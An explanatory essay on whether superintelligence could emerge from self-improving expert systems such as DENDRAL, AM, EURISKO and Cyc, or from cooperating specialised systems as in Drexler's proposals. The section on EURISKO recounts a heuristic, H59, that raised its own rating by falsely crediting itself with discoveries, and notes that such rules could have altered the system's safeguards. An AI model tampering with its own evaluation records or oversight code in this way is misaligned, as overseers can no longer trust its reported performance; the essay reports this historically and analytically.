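# Could a superintelligence emerge from self-improving expert systems or from cooperating specialised systems?

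## Expert systems, specialised systems and superintelligence defined

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of the subject typically treat AI as the mind of a single rational, goal-directed agent.

There are at least two other routes to superintelligence. In one, an expert system, which is a program that solves problems in one field by applying stored expert knowledge, improves its own methods until it surpasses people. In the other, many specialised systems cooperate until together they can do what none can do alone. Each specialised system performs well in one narrow range of tasks and poorly or not at all outside it. Neither route begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person across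 most cognitive tasks.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the system's field, usually in if-then form. The inference engine is a general-purpose program that compares the rules with the facts of the case, applies any rule whose conditions hold, and adds the conclusion to the facts. It repeats this process until it can draw no new conclusions. Many of the rules are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which guide a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success.

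The standard historical example of an expert system is DENDRAL, which researchers at Stanford began in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of unknown organic molecules. Chemists do this with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards a sample with electrons, breaks its molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. They then infer which molecule would have broken up in that way. DENDRAL's core was an algorithm by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that lists, without repeats, every arrangement of a given set of atoms that chemical valence allows. The list is very long for all but small molecules, so DENDRAL uses expert rules to shorten it. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective by the program's makers, treats that shortening as the most important part of the project.

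The simplified rules below illustrate the mechanism. They are not DENDRAL's own code, but they rest on two facts that Lindsay and colleagues give. Single bonds break more readily than double bonds, and a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom (C=O, mass 28) seldom separates from it, so the C=O group comes off whole or stays attached to a larger piece. A molecule with a C=O group in the middle therefore tends to break on either side of the group, which can end up in either fragment. Suppose the unknown molecule has the formula C8H16O and a mass of 128, and its spectrum has strong peaks at 29, 57, 71 and 99.

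- Rule 1: if two fragment masses add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28, then both fragments probably include the same piece of mass 28.
- Rule 2: if two fragments share a piece of mass 28, the molecule contains oxygen, and there are also peaks at each fragment's mass minus 28, then the piece is probably a C=O group with a carbon chain on either side (the molecule is a ketone).
- Rule 3: if the molecule is a ketone, then those two smaller masses are the masses of its chains.

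The engine finds that 57 + 99 = 156 = 128 + 28, so Rule 1 applies. Its conclusion, together with the oxygen in the formula and the peaks at 29 and 71, satisfies Rule 2. Rule 3 then gives one chain of mass 29 (C2H5) and one of mass 71 (C5H11). The two-carbon chain has one possible form and the five-carbon chain has eight, so eight of the molecules with that formula remain as candidates. DENDRAL would then predict a spectrum for each candidate and rank the candidates by their fit to the real one. These rules are heuristics and can mislead, since a C2H4 piece also has a mass of 28.

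DENDRAL's inference engine contains no chemistry. Lindsay and colleagues claim DENDRAL as the first program with a separate knowledge base, which users could edit without changing the code that applied it. They also trace to the project what they call the knowledge principle, which holds that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of a field, and that with enough of it even a simple inference method will do. Most researchers at the time looked to reasoning power instead. If the principle is right, any expert system that is to improve itself will need a supply of new knowledge, because better reasoning alone won't take it far.

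### Why an ordinary expert system stays as it is

Running an expert system does not improve it. The engine applies the same rules to each molecule, and people have to improve those rules. The DENDRAL team demonstrated an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, who saw that the program ran but could do little. He assigned specialists from his laboratory to the project, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked almost daily with the programmer Bruce Buchanan to turn chemists' knowledge into rules.

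This work came to be called knowledge engineering. The effort it takes, known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, became the best-known weakness of expert systems. Experts are scarce and busy, much of what they know is experience and intuition, and the work must be repeated for each new field.

The DENDRAL team tried to automate rule-writing with a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, which took molecules of known structure and their spectra and proposed rules linking the two. In principle, this is an expert system that writes its own knowledge base. But according to *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, a sceptical history of the project, the rule-forming programs never derived new knowledge. Their rules held only within well-defined classes of compound, and they were poor at telling one candidate from another because the selection step favoured processes with general support among the examples.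 "Never" may be harsh, given that the team reported the program's rule formation in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. The criticism of the selection step matters more, because the program had no means of changing how it chose its rules.

The same history gives reason to be cautious about claims of superhuman skill in one field. DENDRAL's reputation for outdoing post-doctoral chemists came from tests on tasks that chemists don't normally face, such as identifying a compound's structure from its composition and mass spectrum alone. A working chemist also knows where the sample came from and how a colleague isolated it.

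### Three things a program might improve

A program can improve its knowledge (the facts and rules it holds about its field), its methods (how it searches and reasons), or the procedure by which it finds, tests and keeps improvements. For DENDRAL, a new rule about how amines break up would improve its knowledge, and a faster way to list possible molecular structures would improve its methods. A better way for Meta-DENDRAL to choose among candidate rules would improve the procedure for finding and keeping improvements.

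Only a gain in the improvement procedure makes the process recursive. Write $K_t$ for the system's knowledge after $t$ rounds, $M_t$ for its methods and $P$ for its improvement procedure. In an ordinary learning program $P$ stays fixed:

$$(K_{t+1}, M_{t+1}) = P(K_t, M_t)$$

Such a program may become very good. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached superhuman play through training procedures that its designers wrote. But the hundredth round of learning uses the same procedure as the first, and if that procedure can only find rules of a certain form, the program will not get beyond rules of that form. In a recursive system the procedure is itself among the things that change:

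$$(K_{t+1}, M_{t+1}, P_{t+1}) = P_t(K_t, M_t, P_t)$$

A gain in one round can now make the next round more productive, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. A program could rewrite its improvement procedure indefinitely and get no better at improving. Self-modification therefore counts as recursive self-improvement only if it makes the system, or its successors, better at producing further improvements.

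The distinction blurs when the program's field is programming. If a program that writes software works on its own code, it improves itself using its ordinary methods, so better methods also make it better at improving itself. A chemistry program's methods do not overlap with its improvement procedure in this way. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s, tried to achieve this overlap by building on expert systems, with heuristics that could modify other heuristics.

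### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument that such a process would run away comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument is short, and in steps it goes like this:

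1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses any person at designing machines, and it could design a better machine than the one people designed.
4. The better machine is a better designer in its turn, so the step repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

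The definition covers all intellectual activities, but the argument uses only one of them, designing AI systems. A system that surpassed people at this but was hopeless at poetry and chemistry would still satisfy step 3. A specialised system might therefore start the process, provided it specialised in AI design.

The argument lacks any account of how large each improvement would be. If each new machine brought half the gain of the one before, the gains would continue forever, but their sum would never exceed twice the first ($1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$). Good thought ultraintelligence lay close to the human level. He considered it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation of that figure, and it concerns only the first jump.

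Good assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate an enormous artificial neural network and learn from experience, with instruction like that of a child, so he did not have an expert system in mind. Anyone who wants to start from a store of if-then rules can still use his argument, but has to apply it to a different kind of machine from the one he described.

### How high to set the bar

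Good measured his machine against a single person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the now usual definition, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

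The forms suit different tasks. A collective, for example, is strongest when its members can work on separate parts of a task at the same time. In Bostrom's view, any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so they can all reach the same results in the long run. A network of specialised systems might therefore begin as a collective superintelligence but need not remain one.

Collective superintelligence is difficult to define because existing organisations already outperform any individual at some tasks. No single engineer could design and build an airliner, but a large manufacturer can. If the standard were the ablest individual, the manufacturer would meet it for that task. So would a network of specialised programs that merely matched the manufacturer, even though it would add no new capability. Bostrom avoids this problem by requiring a collective superintelligence to vastly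 outperform any current cognitive system, including existing organisations, across many very general domains.

Firms also fall short in breadth and speed. An aircraft maker can't do cell biology, and organisations are slow for their size. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. The company reacts only as fast as the employee on the spot, and any extra intelligence it applies went into its procedures months or years earlier.

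Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed a stricter bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. An example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably beat such groups, and perhaps work ten times faster, which means outdoing hundreds of thousands of expert-years of work in about one year. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because experts with unrestricted technology could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem.

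AlphaGo is not a superintelligence by this standard, however well it plays, and neither is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks without exceeding them would fall between AGI and superintelligence. The number of parts does not affect whether a system qualifies, because Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of instances.

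So the same system can pass or fail depending on the bar. Suppose a network of specialised programs ran a drug company's research exactly as well as its present staff. It would exceed any individual chemist at that work, yet it would fail both Bostrom's test for collectives and DeepMind's. The cooperative route looks easy under the individual bar largely because human organisations already outperform individuals. The stricter bar can't be tested directly, because Genewein and colleagues have in mind the best that an ideally coordinated group could achieve, and real firms and research fields are not ideally coordinated. Any judgement will therefore have to rest on indirect evidence.

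### The two routes and the two objections

Genewein and colleagues include recursive improvement and large collectives of agents among their pathways to superintelligence, but their pathways start from AGI. Four positions are relevant to the harder question of whether either process could start from systems that are not general.

- The case for a self-improving expert system is that a program which stores its methods as rules it can edit could improve those rules, including the ones that govern improvement, until it surpassed people.
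- The case for cooperation is that specialised systems could cover enough tasks, and pass work among themselves well enough, to be superintelligent as a whole, as in Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" or the more recent idea of a "patchwork AGI".
- Against both, some hold that a single general system will get there first, a possibility that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, argued over at book length.
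- Others hold that self-improvement will slow before it reaches superintelligence, because each gain is harder to find than the last.

Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that progress will slow, although they think it may well continue to accelerate. They note that frictions in finite natural systems typically bend explosive growth into an S-shaped curve long before it approaches infinity. The two objections are also in tension. If self-improvement stalls early, a general system cannot use it to outpace everything else, and would have to get ahead through scale or a new design.

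## The case for self-improving rule-based programs, and what AM and EURISKO did

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known attempt to build a rule-based program that improves its own rules. His first program, AM (1976), discovered mathematical concepts. He designed its successor, EURISKO, to discover heuristics as well, including heuristics for finding heuristics.

His case builds on the knowledge principle that came out of DENDRAL. Lenat wanted a program to find new knowledge for itself, without waiting for human experts, and he treated a heuristic as a piece of knowledge like any other. A heuristic has a definition, it applies in some situations and not in others, and it builds up a record of success and failure. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, the 1983 paper on the program, recalls that it had at first seemed straightforward to add heuristics as one more field for AM to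 explore. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A program with good heuristics can discover new concepts in a field by altering the concepts it has and keeping the alterations that prove interesting.
2. Heuristics are concepts too, so the same program can discover new heuristics in the same way.
3. Better heuristics make the program better at discovery, including the discovery of heuristics.
4. Each round of discovery can therefore make the next one more productive.

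The improvement procedure $P$ consists of heuristics, which are part of the program's knowledge $K$, so a program that can revise its knowledge can also revise its procedure. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is already better than people at designing machines, whereas Lenat's requires only a program that gets slightly better at finding rules with each round. In a companion paper, Lenat (1983) proposed a single model of theory formation that accounts for the discovery of both heuristics and ordinary concepts.

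The argument depends mostly on step 2. This kind of search suits a field only if altering a good concept yields another good one often enough. AM showed that parts of mathematics have this property, but nobody knew whether heuristics had it too.

### How AM worked

AM began with 243 heuristics and concepts from elementary set theory. It stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots for information such as the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and a number for its worth. EURISKO kept this format. Its frame for set union lists it as a set operation and gives it a worth of 650 on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

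AM's work consisted of small tasks, such as finding examples of a particular concept. It kept the tasks on an agenda, ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them, and repeated this cycle:

1. Take the task at the top of the agenda.
2. Collect the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to its generalisations.
3. Run the heuristics whose conditions hold. They may fill in slots, create new concepts or put new tasks on the agenda.
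4. Use other heuristics to judge how interesting the results are, which affects the rank of later tasks about them.

The definition slot held a short program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. It was written in Lisp, then the usual language of AI research. AM typically made new concepts by editing or combining these tests. For example, the test for a set of sets checks that $s$ is a set and that every element of $s$ is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for lists whose elements are all lists. AM would treat the new test as the definition of a concept, create a frame for it and eventually look for examples and patterns.

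### From lists to Goldbach's conjecture

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, analysed AM's best-known run of discoveries after partly rebuilding AM and EURISKO at MIT. The steps were roughly these:

1. Lenat supplied a test for whether two lists are equal. AM generalised it into a test for whether two lists have the same size.
2. A heuristic named Canonize took the two tests and looked for a function $f$ that would turn one into the other, so that $\text{SameSize}(x, y)$ holds exactly when $\text{Equal}(f(x), f(y))$ does. The function it produced replaces every element with the same token, T. The lists (a, b, c) and (dog, cat, cow) both become (T, T, T).
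3. These rows of Ts behave like the counting numbers, and Lenat named the concept "Numbers". Another heuristic restricted existing operations to the new concept, which gave addition and multiplication.
4. One of AM's heuristics applies when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, and defines the overlap as a new concept. AM found that the factors of some numbers form a pair. The factors of 7 are 1 and 7, for instance, while those of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The numbers whose factors form a pair are the primes.
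5. AM restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes.

The last step is close to Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Haase describes the sums of two primes as exactly the even numbers, which is imprecise, since 2 + 3 = 5. AM couldn't prove the conjecture, and mathematicians already knew every concept on this route, but AM reached this step from set theory without any stored knowledge of primes. Haase recalls that AM seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

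Lenat was also responsible for part of the discovery. AM produced a special kind of list, and Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them. The later steps didn't depend on the name, but the name made it easy for readers to credit AM with more understanding than its code contained.

### What EURISKO added

AM could create concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat came to see this as the reason it stalled. He first tried letting AM's heuristics operate on each other, but the results were terrible "time after time". Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and each slot held a large block of Lisp code. Edits that worked on a two-line definition of a set usually broke a page of code.

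In EURISKO, Lenat spread each heuristic over dozens of small slots. One slot held a quick check of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower, more thorough check, and others held particular kinds of action, such as making a conjecture or defining a concept. The code in a slot shrank from an average of about 60 lines to 3. Each heuristic also had a worth and a record of its running time and results, as ordinary concepts did. The slots had frames, and so did the loop that chose the program's next task, so in principle EURISKO could modify all of them.

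One episode shows how a heuristic could produce knowledge about heuristics. EURISKO had used a rule called H12 many times, and another rule recommended generalising any operator with a long record of success. H12's quick check joined several conditions with AND, so EURISKO made a variant that joined them with OR. The variant passed the quick check more often, but it was actually relevant no more often and saved no time. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another generalising the quick check, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. EURISKO gave each rule some chance of being followed and tracked its performance. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

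This changes the improvement procedure, so it meets the definition of recursion in a small way, but the only gain is avoiding one kind of bad edit. Step 4 of Lenat's argument depends on later heuristics coming faster or being better than earlier ones, and he gives no figures to show that they did or were. The most ambitious kind of self-modification failed. Lenat had put the control loop into frames so that EURISKO could rewrite it, and he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

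Lenat started EURISKO's work in mathematics with about 200 mathematical concepts and 50 heuristics, into which he and two colleagues had condensed most of AM's 243. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. These included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program was going to use it even once. EURISKO derived this from the contrast between multiplying numbers, which is quick, and finding all their factorisations, which is slow. It found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which Lenat thought might be because great mathematicians had already found them.

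EURISKO did better in newer fields. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, applied it to three-dimensional microchips and reported some novel designs and design rules. One device computed two logical functions at once with a handful of parts. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, which gave the program an advantage over a person, who would tire of the search. Human expertise still mattered. The search began at the level of charge carriers moving through materials, but Gibbons, an electronics professor at Stanford, soon had the team move it to the level of conduction paths.

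### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's most famous results came from *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a wargame in which each player designs a fleet of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules run to more than a hundred pages, but tactics are trivial in most battles, so fleet design decides them. A ship has about 50 parameters with about 10 possible values each, which gives about $10^{50}$ designs before the rules exclude any. A fleet can contain up to 100 different designs.

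Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winning design. It tested these rules against earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. The alterations were random at first, but the rules soon guided them towards more numerous, smaller ships with heavier armour.

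The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all the other entrants brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the opponent lost 5 ships in the first exchange of fire and EURISKO lost about 15, which left EURISKO ahead by 81 to 15. After three more exchanges it was ahead by 46 to 1. During the simulations, a tiny lifeboat happened to survive because no weapon could hit it. EURISKO added such a ship to the fleet, as well as a ship that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat.

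EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships won again in 1982. The second win is better evidence of learning, because many of the old designs had become illegal or useless but some general heuristics still held, including one for choosing nearly extreme solutions. EURISKO used this rule to quickly design a ship with almost no defence, which played a key role in the new fleet.

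Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, though he gives no method for that split, and he thought that neither could have won alone. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the program's output, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

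EURISKO got its evaluation signal, the score or feedback a self-improving system uses to decide which changes to keep, from simulated battles and from Lenat's morning reviews. The battles followed the same rules as the tournament, so they were an excellent guide to winning it. Lenat's reviews covered what the battles missed, and a program running on its own would not have had them.

The victories are also weak evidence of skill in naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledged this, and thought the game suited EURISKO because human players had explored its rules so little and relied on analogies with real ships. EURISKO and Lenat together produced superhuman designs in a narrow and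 artificial field.

### The rule that claimed credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team could not at first see why. After monitoring it, they found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating although it had contributed nothing.

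This happened because EURISKO rated heuristics by their results, recorded those results in frames, and let heuristics edit frames. A rule that edited the record could therefore get as high a rating as one that made a discovery, with less work. Ordinary safeguards didn't help, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed the safeguards too. Lenat eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

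The design was attractive because every part of the improvement procedure could itself be improved. The protected code kept part of $P$ fixed so that EURISKO could no longer raise its ratings by tampering with the records. This need not prevent recursive self-improvement, since the rest of the procedure can still change. But people have to design the fixed part, and it has to remain adequate as the rest of the system improves.

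In a second malfunction, EURISKO produced a heuristic that recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics. That heuristic happened to be among the first that EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

### Why progress stopped

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and Brown, traces both the successes and the difficulties to how the programs represented knowledge. Lenat had already given the core of this explanation in his paper on EURISKO, where he argued that AM was really editing small Lisp programs rather than searching a space of mathematical ideas. This worked because Lisp has deep roots in mathematics. Common mathematical functions have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one useful definition often produces another. Lenat wrote that this makes AM's success look much more like a fluke.

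Longer definitions are harder to find by search because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. A language with 20 basic symbols has 400 expressions of two symbols and about $10^{13}$ of ten. A blind search will soon find a useful concept of length two, but may never find one of length ten. AM's early definitions took a couple of lines. As it built concepts out of other concepts, the definitions grew to half a page, and its edits produced something useful less and less often.

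EURISKO's smaller slots restored the success rate, but choosing the slots became the hard part, because circuits and number theory need different ones. EURISKO rarely invented new slots itself, though Lenat thought this was one of the most important things it could do in the long run. In one case, it split an overfull slot for a circuit's parts into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat concluded that a suitable representation is even more necessary than new heuristics.

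Haase found a further cause. If a program starts with $n$ concepts and combines at most $r$ at a time, it can form only about $n^r$ new definitions in one round, or 10,000 for 100 concepts taken in pairs. To go further, it has to combine its new concepts too. Canonize, the heuristic that led AM to numbers, did not make this possible. It worked by recognising a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements. Its output, a row of identical Ts, had too little structure for it to work on again, so Canonize succeeded only once. Haase designed his own program, CYRANO, to turn groupings such as lists of equal length into full concepts that it could group again, but by 1987 CYRANO had not got far enough to show whether this would keep discovery going.

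The two diagnoses are compatible, and both describe faults that a better design might remove. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code using language models, which can make sensible edits to programs far longer than half a page. The mismatch that Lenat and Brown identified may therefore be a smaller obstacle now.

A third limit would remain, which Lenat observed: a discovery program needs some way to carry out or simulate experiments, and it can't get beyond the knowledge in its simulator. Given a simulator of Newtonian physics, it might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. EURISKO did best in fields where the computer could work out the results itself, such as a wargame, by applying the rules. To surpass people in medicine or physics, a program would need real-world experiments, which take time and money.

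### Doubts about the record, and the recovered code

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a complaint about AI research, that it relied on impressive programs whose theoretical content was often unclear. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance, which made it a poor base for others to build on. The complaint had merit, because some published rules depended on undefined phrases, such as two expressions being "structurally similar", and the code behind such a phrase could contain much of the discovery process. The count of 243 heuristics was also generous, because the running program combined some of them into larger pieces and had about 150.

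Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, later judged AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to establish why it succeeded and failed. Haase thought it unusual and admirable that Lenat had returned to AM's failures. But Lenat's follow-up was mostly reflection on his own experience. He derived his conditions for successful discovery from AM and EURISKO and then used them to explain the same two programs, which he admitted was circular.

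For decades outsiders had little chance to check what EURISKO did, because Lenat kept its code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched for filenames from Lenat's thesis and found his old files, including AM, EURISKO and files related to the *Traveller* game, in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version of the program that runs in Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system Lenat used.

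Now that the code runs, researchers can switch off groups of heuristics and see which discoveries disappear, which is the kind of study Dietterich had wanted. The tournament results will be harder to reproduce, because Lenat estimated that more than half of that achievement was his, and the program does not include his daily choices about which rules to keep.

### Cyc and the knowledge threshold

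Lenat concluded that his programs had known too little. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989), he asked why learning programs don't keep learning until they become generally intelligent. He answered that people learn mostly at the fringe of what they already know, often by analogy, so the more they know, the faster they learn. EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows, so it learned slowly.

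In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) had developed this view into a programme for AI research. An example from DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum helped found, illustrates it. The compound C20H43N had 42,867,912 candidate structures on topological grounds alone. Rules about valence, mass spectra and basic chemistry reduced these to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting additional data from nuclear magnetic resonance reduced them to one, leaving no need for clever search.

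Lenat and Feigenbaum distinguished three levels of knowledge for any task. At the lowest, a program knows just enough to state the problem. The second is competence, the level of a typical practitioner. Until the program reaches competence, each added piece of knowledge brings a growing payoff. They thought 50 to 1,000 rules would suffice for many practical tasks. About as many again would take the program much of the way to the third level, the complete expert, who can handle almost all the rare cases. Beyond this point, each further piece of knowledge is worth less.

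This curve flattens out at about the level of the best human experts, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reach superintelligence by adding rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to get past this limit by giving programs broader knowledge. Expert systems were brittle, failing absurdly on problems just outside their field. A program for diagnosing skin disease, for example, might conclude that an old car with reddish spots had measles. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies with distant fields, and Lenat and Feigenbaum expected machines to need to do the same. They also counted reasoning strategies as knowledge, so a large enough store of knowledge could include them.

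Lenat had begun to build the necessary store of knowledge in late 1984, in a project named Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. Its staff entered by hand the common knowledge that newspaper writers assume their readers have. Lenat expected the system to eventually take over most of the learning. If learning gets easier as the system knows more, then beyond some number of facts it takes less work to let the system learn a new one than to have a person enter it.

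By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. He expected the crossover at roughly that point, after which Cyc would learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He offered 1 September 1994 as a tongue-in-cheek date for when machines would learn. As early evidence, he reported that each new fact was taking less work to enter, because the staff could increasingly describe new things in terms already in the system. However, this is a fall in $c_h$ and is little evidence about $c_m$.

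The crossover did not happen by that date. People found practical uses for Cyc, but its knowledge was still written and checked by hand for decades, and it never became the self-educating system that Lenat forecast. According to White_Flame, Lenat originally intended Cyc to be a knowledge assistant to EURISKO's discovery engine. Combining the two would have been the most direct test of his belief that EURISKO stalled for lack of knowledge.

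Cyc's history counts heavily against the plan of reaching the threshold by hand, but it doesn't refute the idea that knowledge speeds up learning. The threshold may lie higher than Lenat guessed, or hand-written statements may be the wrong kind of knowledge to start from. Programs that learn mostly from online text did eventually arrive as language models. They acquired their broad knowledge by statistical training, without starting from a hand-built store like Cyc's.

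## The case that cooperating specialised systems could add up to a superintelligence

EURISKO and Cyc were both attempts to get one program to overcome its own limits by learning. In a cooperative system, no program has to do this alone. Each can stay narrow, and need not improve, as long as together they cover enough tasks and each task is sent to one that can do it.

### Minsky, Simon, and List and Pettit

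Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the human mind is itself a large collection of simple processes working together. He called these processes agents, and none of them is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it on top. If Minsky was right, general intelligence can arise from specialised parts alone.

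Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why complex systems so often have separable parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. He gave the example of a watchmaker whose watches have 1,000 pieces and who loses any unfinished assembly when the telephone rings. If the chance of a call is 1 in 100 for each piece added, he completes a watch in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts ($0.99^{1000}$). A rival who makes stable units of ten pieces completes about nine in ten of them ($0.99^{10}$). AI developers who build from separate specialists get a similar benefit, but only for problems that divide into parts that can be solved almost independently.

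The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, with judgements that can differ from their members'. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Two think the contract was valid and two think the defendant did what the contract forbade, but only one thinks both. If the court votes on each point separately, it finds against the defendant, although two of the three judges would not. By the same reasoning, a network of AI systems could reach conclusions that most of its members would reject.

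### Building specialists from a general learner

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to get superhuman work out of AI without building a dangerous agent. He assumed that some AI system could already rewrite AI systems to make them more intelligent, and that nobody understood its inner workings. Its developers would then do the following:

1. Use the system to produce the smallest program that can still learn as well as the original. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the measure of size.) Facts take up space and people can teach them later, so the small program loses its knowledge but keeps its ability to learn.
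2. Copy the small program many times and teach each copy one field, using material that people have checked.
3. Shrink each copy again to strip out whatever its field does not need, which may include the ability to learn.
4. Connect the specialists so that they can handle whole problems together.

Drexler's worked example is a system for engineering design. One specialist discusses the requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a formal specification. Design generators propose solutions, and evaluators test them in simulation. A curator stores new, good designs in a catalogue that the generators can draw on later. Drexler points out that the catalogue amounts to a growing set of provisional if-then rules for engineering. The system therefore accumulates rules as an expert system does, but simulated tests take the place of the chemists who wrote rules for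 DENDRAL.

The proposal only partly supports the cooperative route, because step 1 requires a system that is already general and close to superintelligent. But it does add a reason to believe in step 4. Engineering teams, market economies and large software systems all get very broad abilities from narrow parts. Drexler also warned that a combination of safe specialists could have "effectively unconstrained" capabilities.

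### Services that develop services

In his 2019 report, Drexler started from a collection of services, which are systems that perform a bounded task for a client, rather than from a general learner as he had before. He argued that ordinary automation would eventually make the collection superintelligent. He reasoned that AI will progressively automate and speed up all human tasks, and therefore AI research, because the research tasks that people still do are human tasks.

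None of these research tasks requires universal competence. Designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for a network architecture and designing a chip are different jobs, and the people who do them need only loose contact with one another. By 2017, programs were already searching for good network architectures and better training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected this to remain true for some time. But he thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

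This changes where the recursion happens. In EURISKO, the improvement procedure $P$ was a set of heuristics inside the program it improved. In Drexler's model, $P$ consists of all the services that contribute to AI research, and, as he puts it, "stable systems build stable systems". For example, a service for designing architectures could produce a better chip-design service, and the resulting chips could let the first service test more architectures. The research process would then be better at improving itself, although neither service would have modified its own code.

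The arrangement has practical advantages over self-modification. A developer can collect experience from many copies of a product, such as every car in a self-driving fleet, then train an improved version centrally and test it before release. The arrangement could also prevent the kind of fault that H59 caused in EURISKO, because a product without access to the developer's test records can't inflate its own rating.

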